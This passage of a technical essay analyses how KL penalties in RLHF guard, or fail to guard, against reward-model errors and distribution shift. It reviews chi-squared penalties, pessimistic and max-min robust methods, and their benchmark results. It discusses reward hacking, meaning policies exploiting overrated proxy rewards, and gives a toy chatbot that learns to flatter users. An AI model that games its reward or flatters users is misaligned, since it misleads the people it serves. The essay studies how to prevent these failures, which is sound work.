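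It isn't enough for the proxy to be right on average at each level of quality. In their counterexample, V is a standard Gaussian, and the error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. An agent that selects for very high proxy rewards ends up with actions of middling quality, because only those have large errors. The expected true reward then levels off instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but within the interval the selection still favors higher V, so the limit is 1.)

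### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, the 7-billion-parameter Starling and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a Llama chat model, which is closer to a realistic reference policy. The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier.

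Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average score.

These results are only moderate evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models. The first row of the table above depends on scores that π0 produces once in a billion samples, so 30,000 samples would almost certainly contain none. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the score, not of its error, although the score could be light-tailed despite a heavy-tailed error only if the true reward happened to offset that error.

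### Outcomes the reference distribution leaves out

A heavy tail can also go unnoticed when the reference is the empirical distribution P̂. P̂ contains finitely many losses, so the worst case over a KL ball around it is always finite, which is no evidence that the true worst case is finite. With a heavy tail, the computed worst case keeps growing as more records arrive. If the tail is 1/y³, the largest of n losses is typically around the cube root of n. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 who only moves probability to that one loss can raise the expected loss by about 0.3 with a thousand records, 1.2 with a million and 6.8 with a billion.

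The worst-case expected loss stays finite only because the adversary can't introduce a loss larger than any in the records. The KL penalty restricts the agent in the same way, which protects it from choosing overrated actions that π0 never takes.

A designer who expects new outcomes can add them to P by hand. If P assigns 1 percent probability to a range of losses that nobody has observed, an adversary can raise that probability to 10 percent at a divergence of 0.14. The designer must also choose how losses are distributed within that range, and if that distribution has a heavy tail, the worst case is infinite again.

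### Bounded rewards and large errors

The simplest way to keep the objective finite is to bound the reward. Language-model scores are technically already bounded, because a model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many texts. Developers can also clip the scores, as researchers do with Atari games, where they limit each change in score to the range from −1 to 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can also introduce errors. If a trading agent's profits are clipped, for example, its reward doesn't reflect the full size of its largest gains and losses.

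An error can dominate the policy even when the reward is bounded. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with all rewards between 0 and 1. The reference policy has probability 1/2 of giving a standard reply with reward 0.5. Two other replies, with rewards 1 and 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. The remaining probability goes to a poor reply with reward 0.

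With probability about 0.14, neither rare reply appears in the data, so the data can't show which one is good. Suppose the fitted reward model swaps the two. The table shows the result for n = 1,000, where π0 earns a true reward of 0.25. The last two columns use a penalty that adds a chi-squared term to the KL divergence.

| β | KL penalty: probability of the overrated reply | KL penalty: true reward | KL plus chi-squared: probability of the overrated reply | KL plus chi-squared: true reward |
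|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.030 | 0.470 | 0.002 | 0.437 |
| 0.05 | 0.957 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.497 |
| 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.476 |

Under the KL penalty, the overrated reply becomes more likely than the standard one when β falls below 1/(2 log n), which is 0.072 here. A designer who knew to set β near 0.145 would lose little. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to show that sometimes no β works well.

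A kind of response with small reference probability p gets most of the probability after tilting once its proxy advantage exceeds roughly β log(1/p). Huang and colleagues describe β = 0.05 as a standard setting for one common training method. At that value, the threshold is about 1.04 for responses that π0 produces once in a billion times and 0.35 for those it produces once in a thousand. Here p is the total probability of all responses with the same flaw, so a flaw that many different texts share has a lower threshold.

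### Why squared error leads to chi-squared divergence

The KL-penalized policy is robust to errors that grow no faster than β log(1/π0(a)) as actions become rarer. Reward models don't come with such a guarantee, because developers fit them to responses from π0 and the usual theory limits only their average squared error on those responses. If the root-mean-square error under π0 is ε, an action's error can be as large as ε/√π0(a). With ε = 0.01, this allows an error of 10 for an action that π0 takes once in a million times and 316 for one it takes once in a billion. At β = 1, the corresponding KL limits are 13.8 and 20.7.

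The divergence that matches a limit on squared error is chi-squared, the variance under π0 of the ratio π/π0. The average error under a new policy π is the average under π0 of that ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π[|e|] ≤ ε √(1 + χ²(π‖π0))

Huang and colleagues prove a version for differences in reward between two responses, because comparisons reveal only differences. No inequality of this kind holds for KL. Suppose π0 takes an action once in a million times and the proxy overrates it by 10, so that ε = 0.01. A policy that takes the action a tenth of the time has an average error of 1, a KL divergence of 1.06 and a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000. If the action is ten thousand times rarer under π0 and the proxy overrates it by 1,000, ε is still 0.01. The same policy's average error rises to 100, but its KL divergence rises only to 1.98. Its chi-squared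 divergence rises to about 100 million, in proportion to the square of the error.

Chi-squared balls also work better with heavy tails. If the variance of Q/P is at most v, then by the same inequality the expected loss can rise by at most σ√v, where σ is the loss's standard deviation under P. For the power-law loss, this bound is 0.39 at v = 0.2, which corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.1 for small shifts. The policies in the earlier power-law table have chi-squared divergences of about 10^5, 10^7 and 10^9, so a chi-squared penalty is large for the same policies whose KL penalty is close to zero. Chi-squared balls fail too if the loss has infinite variance.

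Hu and Hong prove that six other measures of distance, including the Hellinger distance and total variation, are no better than KL. Each is small whenever KL is small, so a ball in any of them contains a KL ball, over which the worst case is already infinite. To fix this, they suggest keeping the KL ball but also limiting the likelihood ratio. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring fraction q of π0's actions, cap that ratio at 1/q.

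For the least probable texts, real proxy errors may well grow more slowly than log(1/π0), because reward models give most texts scores within a narrow range. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found scored 1.9 above average, and for a text so improbable, a KL penalty with any β above 0.0014 is large enough to offset an error of that size. The dangerous errors, which a test for heavy tails doesn't measure, are in responses that are merely uncommon, where log(1/π0) is perhaps 10 or 20 and an error of one point can be decisive.

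### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues turn the inequality into a training method, χPO. It modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO treats β log(π/π0) as a response's reward and trains the policy so that these rewards predict people's choices. χPO uses

β (π/π0 + log(π/π0))

instead. The resulting policy is optimal for a penalty that combines KL with half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part stays because chi-squared alone can push an action's probability to exactly zero, where the formula for the reward breaks down. Its weight can be very small without affecting the guarantee.

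The new term limits how much any response's probability can rise relative to π0. If rewards span a range R, the ratio π/π0 is at most on the order of 1 + R/β, while under KL alone it can be on the order of exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, 1 + R/β is 21 and exp(R/β) is about 485 million.

Their theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. The shortfall in true reward is about β(1 + χ²(π*‖π0)), the loss from being cautious, plus about ε²/β, the reward-model error that the penalty fails to offset. The trained policy therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately, even if they cover others badly. The best β is proportional to ε and so shrinks like 1/√n, the same rate as the PAC-Bayes coefficient. The theorem assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. If some error on π0's own responses persisted as n grew, ε would stop shrinking,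 and so would the best β.

The guarantee's constants also grow exponentially with the range of rewards, and Huang and colleagues don't know how to find the best β from data. They prove that no method can achieve the same guarantee if people's preferences needn't follow a single score for each response.

They tested χPO on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. Each figure is a win rate in percent, averaged over three seeds.

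| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, β = 0.05 with one pass, the difference is within the noise. χPO is far better when the penalty is too weak or training goes on too long. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at the same β, where χPO's second penalty keeps it closer to π0. The experiment shows that χPO is less sensitive to a bad choice of β, which matters when the right value is unknown, but not that it beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

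### Lowering the reward instead of penalizing the policy

Both penalties discourage responses that are rare under π0, even when the reward model scores them accurately. The gambler had the same problem with the sure payment, which the KL penalty's error set treats as no more certain than the machine. A pessimistic reward model builds the caution into the reward, so if it never overrated a response, the agent could maximize that reward without a penalty.

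In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an ordinary reward model with this aim. At each step, they draw 64 responses from a base model and keep the one with the highest score. They then adjust the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response, while still requiring it to predict the human comparisons. This lowers scores mainly where the comparisons leave room for doubt.

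They used the same summarization task and model size, but a different language model to judge the summaries against human-written ones. For the final step, they used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty.

| Reward model | Win rate with penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
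| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained with the ordinary reward model but helped the one trained with the pessimistic model, where the best policy had a divergence of 114. Xu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty can exclude good policies once the reward is pessimistic. The table supports this, but it also shows that an ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost as well, at 40.2 percent compared with 40.8 percent.

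Their second task gives stronger evidence for pessimism. The model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and the classifier that generated the training preferences also scored the results, so the true reward was available. The pessimistic method scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO, 92.8 for χPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. They had cut the training data to about a quarter of what earlier work used, and caution about sampling error should help most when the dataset is small.

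### The worst case over correlated proxies

A designer who cannot bound the error may still be willing to assume that the proxy and the true reward are correlated on π0's behavior. Laidlaw and co-authors based a method called ORPO on this assumption. It penalizes the square root of a chi-squared divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) solves for the exact worst case under the same assumption.

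Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π0, and let ω be their correlation. The true reward then equals ω times the proxy plus √(1 − ω²) times some standardized quantity W that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary chooses W. If m is the policy's expected proxy reward, the worst case is

ω m − √(1 − ω²) √(χ²(π‖π0) − m²)

In the same units, ORPO maximizes m − √(1 − ω²) √χ²(π‖π0). In sequential problems, the divergence compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair.

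The formulas differ in two ways. Relative to the proxy reward, the exact penalty is heavier by a factor of 1/ω, so at ω = 0.4 its weight is 2.29 instead of 0.92. But it leaves out the part of the shift that is linear in the proxy. Suppose a policy multiplies each action's probability by 1 + 0.3 times its standardized proxy reward, and no reward is low enough to make that factor negative. Then m is 0.3, χ² is 0.09 and the penalty is zero. The true reward rises by exactly 0.3ω whatever W is, because the correlation fixes the result. An exponential tilt gives the highest-scoring actions more weight than this policy does, and that extra weight means W can affect the true reward.

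Unlike the KL guarantee, this one concerns improvement over π0. The true reward of π0 is zero in these units, so if the worst case is positive, the new policy beats π0 under every reward with the assumed mean, variance and correlation. The guarantee holds only if the new policy avoids anything π0 never does, because the correlation under π0 doesn't limit the rewards for those actions and the adversary can make them arbitrarily bad.

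Liu and colleagues compared the methods in five environments, with five random seeds each. In one, a traffic simulation, the proxy rewards speed when the true aim is a short commute. In another, a language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion supplies the true reward. Liu and colleagues found no principled way to choose ω, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose.

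The max-min policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO and were competitive with it on the true reward. Their worst-case advantage comes partly from being trained to maximize worst-case reward and partly from better estimation. Both methods need the ratio of visit frequencies, which a second network estimates, and ORPO's usual training stops before that network is fully trained. Training the network longer made ORPO more robust and cut the time its policies spent in situations π0 never reached. Liu and colleagues reported the frequency of trajectories through such situations separately and excluded them from the scores, which therefore leave out the cases where the worst case has no limit.

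A broader test on traffic and pandemic control used 1,000 possible true rewards, sampled at each of several correlations. The max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over much of the range. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features did better at some correlations, but it performed worse when the scoring used features missing from its training.

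### Arguments for keeping KL

KL has the serious advantage of being easy to compute. The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum of terms for its tokens, which training software can average over samples. Chi-squared depends on the ratio π/π0 rather than its logarithm, so a few samples with extreme ratios can dominate an estimate. If a policy makes each of 200 tokens 10 percent more likely, the log-ratio is 19, but the ratio is about 190 million. When Liu and colleagues estimated the ratio more thoroughly, training time for the glucose task rose from about 7 hours to 37. χPO avoids estimating the divergence, but it has to clip extreme ratios.

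Chi-squared can also be much too cautious for long responses. Suppose a policy changes each of 200 independent tokens slightly, with a chi-squared divergence of 0.05 per token. The KL divergences add up to about 5. But 1 + χ² multiplies across tokens, reaching 1.05^200, or about 17,000, so the bound allows the average error to be 131 times its value under π0. The average error would be that large only if the errors were almost perfectly aligned with the policy's changes.

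The policy that Xu and colleagues trained with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty shows how loose the chi-squared bound can be. Since KL(π‖π0) is at most log(1 + χ²(π‖π0)), the policy's KL divergence of 9.2 means that 1 + χ² is at least 9,900. The bound on its average error is therefore at least 99 times the root-mean-square error under π0. Yet this policy won 40.2 percent of its comparisons with human summaries, while the supervised model it started from won 25.6 percent.

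## Shifted prompts and preferences in language-model training

A high win rate on one summarization task doesn't show how a language model will behave with other prompts or for other users. In machine learning, "distribution shift" usually means this kind of difference between training and deployment. A KL penalty measures a different change, though it may sound like protection against distribution shift.

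The prompts can change, as when a chatbot trained on English questions starts to receive Spanish ones. The preferences behind the reward can change too. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences among annotators, biased selection and drift over time. The model's outputs also change during training, as the policy moves away from π0 and produces responses that nobody has compared. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), Xu, Vemuri and colleagues call a change in users exogenous and a change in outputs endogenous.

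Only the change in outputs enters the penalty, which in full is

β E_{x∼D}[KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x))]

where x is a prompt and D is the distribution of training prompts. A model that never left π0 has a penalty of zero and can still fail every Spanish question. A policy could even match π0 on every training prompt and write nonsense on all the others. In practice a small change on the training prompts probably means a small change elsewhere, because the same parameters produce both, but the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

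A shift in preferences amounts to an error in the proxy reward, so the policy's robustness to reward error covers some of these shifts. But the penalty strength β and the reference policy π0 determine which shifts are covered, regardless of who the new users are.

### One prompt at a time

Suppose the reward is known and the policy can respond to each prompt independently of the others. The value of a policy on prompt x is

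V_π(x) = E_π[r(x, a)] − β KL(π(·|x)‖π0(·|x))

and the agent maximizes the average of V_π(x) over D. It does this by maximizing V_π(x) separately for every prompt, which gives

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy π* does not depend on the prompt distribution D. A robust version of the objective would maximize the lowest average of V_π(x) over all prompt distributions D′ in some set. Since π* has the highest value on every prompt, it also has the highest average under every D′, and therefore the highest worst case. The robust agent can choose π* whatever the set.

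For example, suppose 90 percent of users ask the chatbot for an opinion on a poem, and a flattering reply scores one point higher than a plain one. The rest ask it to check a calculation, and flattery scores one point lower. With β = 1 and a reference probability of 0.2 in both cases, the optimal policy flatters with probability 0.40 on poem requests and 0.08 on calculation requests. An adversary limited to a KL ball of radius 0.1 can lower the share of poem requests to 74.3 percent, the same shift as in the casino gamble. The average value falls from 0.252 to 0.185, but no other policy would do better.

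### When prompts share a policy

A language model can't treat every prompt separately, because the same parameters shape its responses to all of them. In the extreme case, the chatbot must flatter everyone with the same probability. Under the training mix, the average reward for flattery is 0.8, and the optimal probability is 0.36. Under the worst mix in the ball, the average reward is only 0.486, and the robust choice is 0.29. Choosing 0.29 instead of 0.36 lowers the KL-penalized objective by 0.010 if the mix stays the same and raises it by 0.011 under the worst mix.

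Raising β to 1.65 would have the same effect here, since the ordinary KL-penalized policy would then also flatter with probability 0.29. The larger penalty protects against this prompt shift only because π0 happens to suit the prompts that become more common.

If the two kinds of prompt are equally common in training, the average reward for flattery is zero, so the KL-penalized policy keeps π0's flattery probability of 0.2 for every β. The worst mix in a ball of radius 0.1 has only 28 percent poets, and the robust policy at β = 1 flatters with probability 0.14. Guarding against this shift requires moving away from π0, and no value of β makes the KL-penalized policy do that.

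Prompt shift also matters if the reward model learned from too few examples of some prompts. Suppose the chatbot again has a separate policy for each kind of prompt, but when users want a calculation checked, the reward model scores flattery one point above the alternative instead of one point below it. The chatbot then flatters everyone with probability 0.40. Training still raises the average true reward by 0.16 when 90 percent of users are poets, but it gains nothing with an even mix and does harm with fewer poets. An adversary who reweights prompts by their value under this reward model wouldn't help, because the calculation prompts receive misleadingly high scores. The designer would have to make the reward model itself robust.

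### A second ball around the training data

The robust objective combines the agent's KL penalty with a KL ball for the prompts:

maximize over π: min { E_{x∼D′}[V_π(x)] : KL(D′‖D) ≤ ρ }

By the dual formula, this equals a maximization over π and λ > 0 of

−λ log E_{x∼D}[exp(−V_π(x)/λ)] − λρ

As in Melo's model of costly information, the solution has two tilts. It tilts responses toward higher reward at temperature β and prompts toward lower value at temperature λ. If the policy can be chosen separately for each prompt, its optimal value on prompt x is β log Z(x), so the adversary multiplies that prompt's probability by a factor proportional to Z(x)^(−β/λ).

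Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train with this objective but mainly measure shifts in the prompts by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In reward learning, they also add an adversary that gives more weight to the comparisons the reward model predicts badly. Their policy algorithm draws one response per prompt, so a prompt gains weight if it is hard, but also if that one response happened to score badly.

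Xu, Vemuri and colleagues apply a KL ball to DPO. If the policy's implied rewards give probability p to the choice an annotator made, the DPO loss for that comparison is −log p. Their method, KLDPO, weights the comparison in proportion to exp(−log p/τ), which is p^(−1/τ), where τ is a temperature they set by hand.

Some of their settings make the adversary very aggressive. At τ = 0.1, a comparison with p = 0.50 gets 1.2 times the weight of one with p = 0.51. At τ = 0.005, which they use for their larger models, it gets 52 times the weight. As with multiplier preferences, fixing the temperature does not fix the radius. For roughly Gaussian losses, τ = 0.005 corresponds to a radius of 0.02 when the standard deviation of the losses is 0.001 and a radius of 0.5 when it is 0.005. The standard deviation changes during training.

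Robustness may also slow learning. In Xu, Vemuri and colleagues' bounds, the error in the fitted parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO, so 16 times the data would halve the error instead of cutting it to a quarter. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, object that these proofs apply a result for fixed parameters to parameters chosen from the data. They prove the n^(−1/2) rate for their own robust method and conclude that robustness does not reduce statistical efficiency. However, the constant in their bound for KL balls grows exponentially with the largest loss divided by the temperature, so robustness could still add substantial error at realistic sample sizes.

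### Labels that nobody gave

A KL ball contains only distributions over outcomes already in the data, so it can't reverse a label. If a pair of replies appears once in the data, with the first preferred, no distribution in the ball includes a preference for the second. New users with the opposite taste are covered only to the extent that other comparisons in the data already reflect it.

*TPO* (2026) uses Wasserstein balls, which can move probability to labels outside the data, and gives separate balls to the labels, the prompts and the weights of different groups of users. The effect on the labels is easy to calculate. Let m be the margin, the implied reward of the preferred reply minus that of the other. If the adversary can flip the label with probability s, the loss for a positive margin becomes

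−log σ(m) + s m

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Ordinary DPO has no second term, so it keeps increasing the margin and moves ever further from π0 on that pair. With the extra term, the best margin is log((1 − s)/s), or 2.9 for s = 0.05. Here the doubt about preferences limits the policy's movement where β alone had failed to.

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and lets the adversary change only the preference probabilities. It argues that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and responses, while human preferences stay noisy however much data one collects. This is a good argument about sampling error, but it doesn't cover what happens when a chatbot is given to new users who ask different questions.

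### Tests with shifted preferences

The experiments compare methods with and without an adversary, mostly at the same β, so they test the effect of adding the second ball, not whether the KL penalty protects against shift.

In the most controlled test, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write emotional text. A classifier scored each text for anger and fear, and the training reward was 0.1 times the anger score plus 0.9 times the fear score. They then evaluated the models on rewards that gave anger increasing weight. DPO's score fell steeply as the weights moved further from those used in training, while the scores of KLDPO and WDPO, a version with a Wasserstein ball, stayed roughly level.

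This shift fits in a KL ball of moderate size. The scores lie between 0 and 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers one text to another is the logistic function σ of the difference in their rewards. Even if the evaluation counts only anger, the largest change in that probability is from 0.31 to 0.73, a KL divergence of 0.37. A ball of that radius around the training distribution therefore contains every mixture in the test, as long as the prompts and texts stay the same.

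Sahu and Wells repeated the test with a regression method, REBEL. In each round, REBEL draws two responses to a prompt and adjusts the policy so that the change in their relative log-probability matches their difference in reward. The adversary gives more weight to pairs with a large squared error. Sahu and Wells tried Wasserstein, KL and chi-squared balls, and the chi-squared version maintained its reward best across the whole range of mixtures.

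They also trained Llama models on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset, with preferences from the reward model ArmoRM, and tested them on human preferences from a different dataset, HH-RLHF. A win means training raised the probability of the reply people chose relative to the one they rejected. Figures are percentages of test pairs.

| Method | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
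|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| DPO, Wasserstein ball | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| DPO, KL ball | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 | 75.0 |
| REBEL, Wasserstein ball | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| REBEL, KL ball | 76.4 | 77.3 |
| REBEL, chi-squared ball | 77.3 | 78.0 |

Training against each adversary helped, but the differences between the three balls are smaller than the reported margins of error, which range from 1.0 to 1.4 points for the robust REBEL methods. If the chi-squared ball is really better, this may be because its weights grow linearly with the loss above a threshold, while the KL weights grow exponentially and can become concentrated on pairs whose rewards are just noisy. The test also uses the probabilities the models assign to existing replies, so it doesn't measure the quality of what they write.

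Xu, Vemuri and colleagues report larger gains on general benchmarks, again after training on HelpSteer2 prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO with τ = 0.01 raised scores from 0.62 to 0.75 on following instructions and from 0.03 to 0.22 on hard mathematics, but lowered the score on multistep reasoning from 0.44 to 0.36. The DPO baseline of 0.03 in mathematics is suspiciously low. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO scored 0.08, so DPO may have damaged the larger model in a way that KLDPO avoided. The researchers didn't run WDPO on the larger model because it needs a second gradient calculation at every step.

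### Tests with shifted prompts

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection and tested them on RewardBench, where a model must give the better of two replies the higher score. The Gemma figures are averages over five runs, with standard errors.

| Radius ρ (total variation) | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
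| 0 (standard training) | 72.3 ± 0.4 | 79.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 ± 0.1 | 77.6 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.5 | 78.8 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 ± 4.0 | 69.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 ± 8.7 | 66.4 |

The small gains for Gemma are within the noise, and Mistral got worse at every radius. At ρ = 0.2, Gemma's accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.4 percent on reasoning but fell from 45.0 to 42.5 percent on difficult chat. Mandal and colleagues say they don't know why robustness should help with reasoning in particular.

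Large radii fail because the adversary works on small batches. In a batch of 16 comparisons, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary give the worst one about a quarter of the total weight, and a radius of 1 lets it ignore the other 15. One Gemma run at ρ = 1 still scored 73.4 percent, so the low average seems to come partly from runs where training broke down.

The results for trained policies are slightly better. Robust reinforcement learning with ρ = 0.1 raised Gemma's accuracy from 66.9 to 68.1 percent on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 59.9 to 61.6 percent on MT-Bench, a set of conversations. Most other values of ρ made little difference. Robust DPO raised MT-Bench accuracy from 61.1 to 64.4 percent at ρ = 0.4. At ρ = 1 it also raised accuracy on the original Unified-Feedback distribution from 60.9 to 64.5 percent. Protection against a shift shouldn't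 help where there is no shift, so the extra weight on difficult examples probably improved training in some other way.

None of these radii corresponds to a measured difference between training and test prompts. If no RewardBench prompt occurs in the training data, the total variation distance between the two sets is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. In that case, the only ball in the table that contains the test prompts is the one at ρ = 1, where accuracy collapsed. One could instead treat both sets as samples from broad, overlapping distributions over prompts, but nobody knows how far apart those distributions are.

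### Reweighting the model's own responses

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the adversary reweight parts of the responses that the model writes during training. They split each response into at most eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting at tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.05. The adversary gives more weight to spans with a high loss, which are those whose tokens turned out worse than expected. The baseline, RTO, is a reinforcement-learning method with a reward for each token.

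The radius was fixed at 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-squared, which aren't comparable. For small shifts, the adversary can raise the average loss by up to 0.14 standard deviations in the KL ball and 0.32 in the chi-squared ball, so any difference between the methods may come from the size of the ball as much as its shape. The table shows accuracy in percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 mathematics problems.

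| Test | RTO | KL ball | Chi-squared ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school arithmetic | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K with a prompt to reason step by step | 74.4 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

The chi-squared version gained 5.5 points on ordinary GSM8K, which Jin and colleagues consider the test closest to the training data, but only 0.8 on the Spanish translation. If the gains came from robustness to shift, they should be largest where the test differs most from training. The Spanish test lies outside the ball because reweighting spans of English solutions can't produce Spanish ones.

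Other differences between the runs may explain part of the gains. The robust runs started with a KL coefficient of 0.005, compared with 0.01 for the baseline, and collected twice as many responses per round. Each result comes from a single training run. Without a shift, the robust methods scored almost as well as RTO. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K, RTO scored 80.2 percent, the KL version 80.1 and the chi-squared version 79.8.

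On programming tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the KL version beat RTO by 9.6 points on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and by 2.7 on the harder LiveCodeBench. It scored 2.4 points lower than RTO on HumanEval, which asks for single functions. But supervised fine-tuning, which uses no adversary or reinforcement learning, scored 69.4 percent on MBPP, close to the KL version's 70.2 and well above RTO's 60.6. On LiveCodeBench, it tied with the KL version at 40.5. On those two tests, most of the apparent gain from robustness therefore only recovers what RTO had lost relative to supervised fine-tuning.
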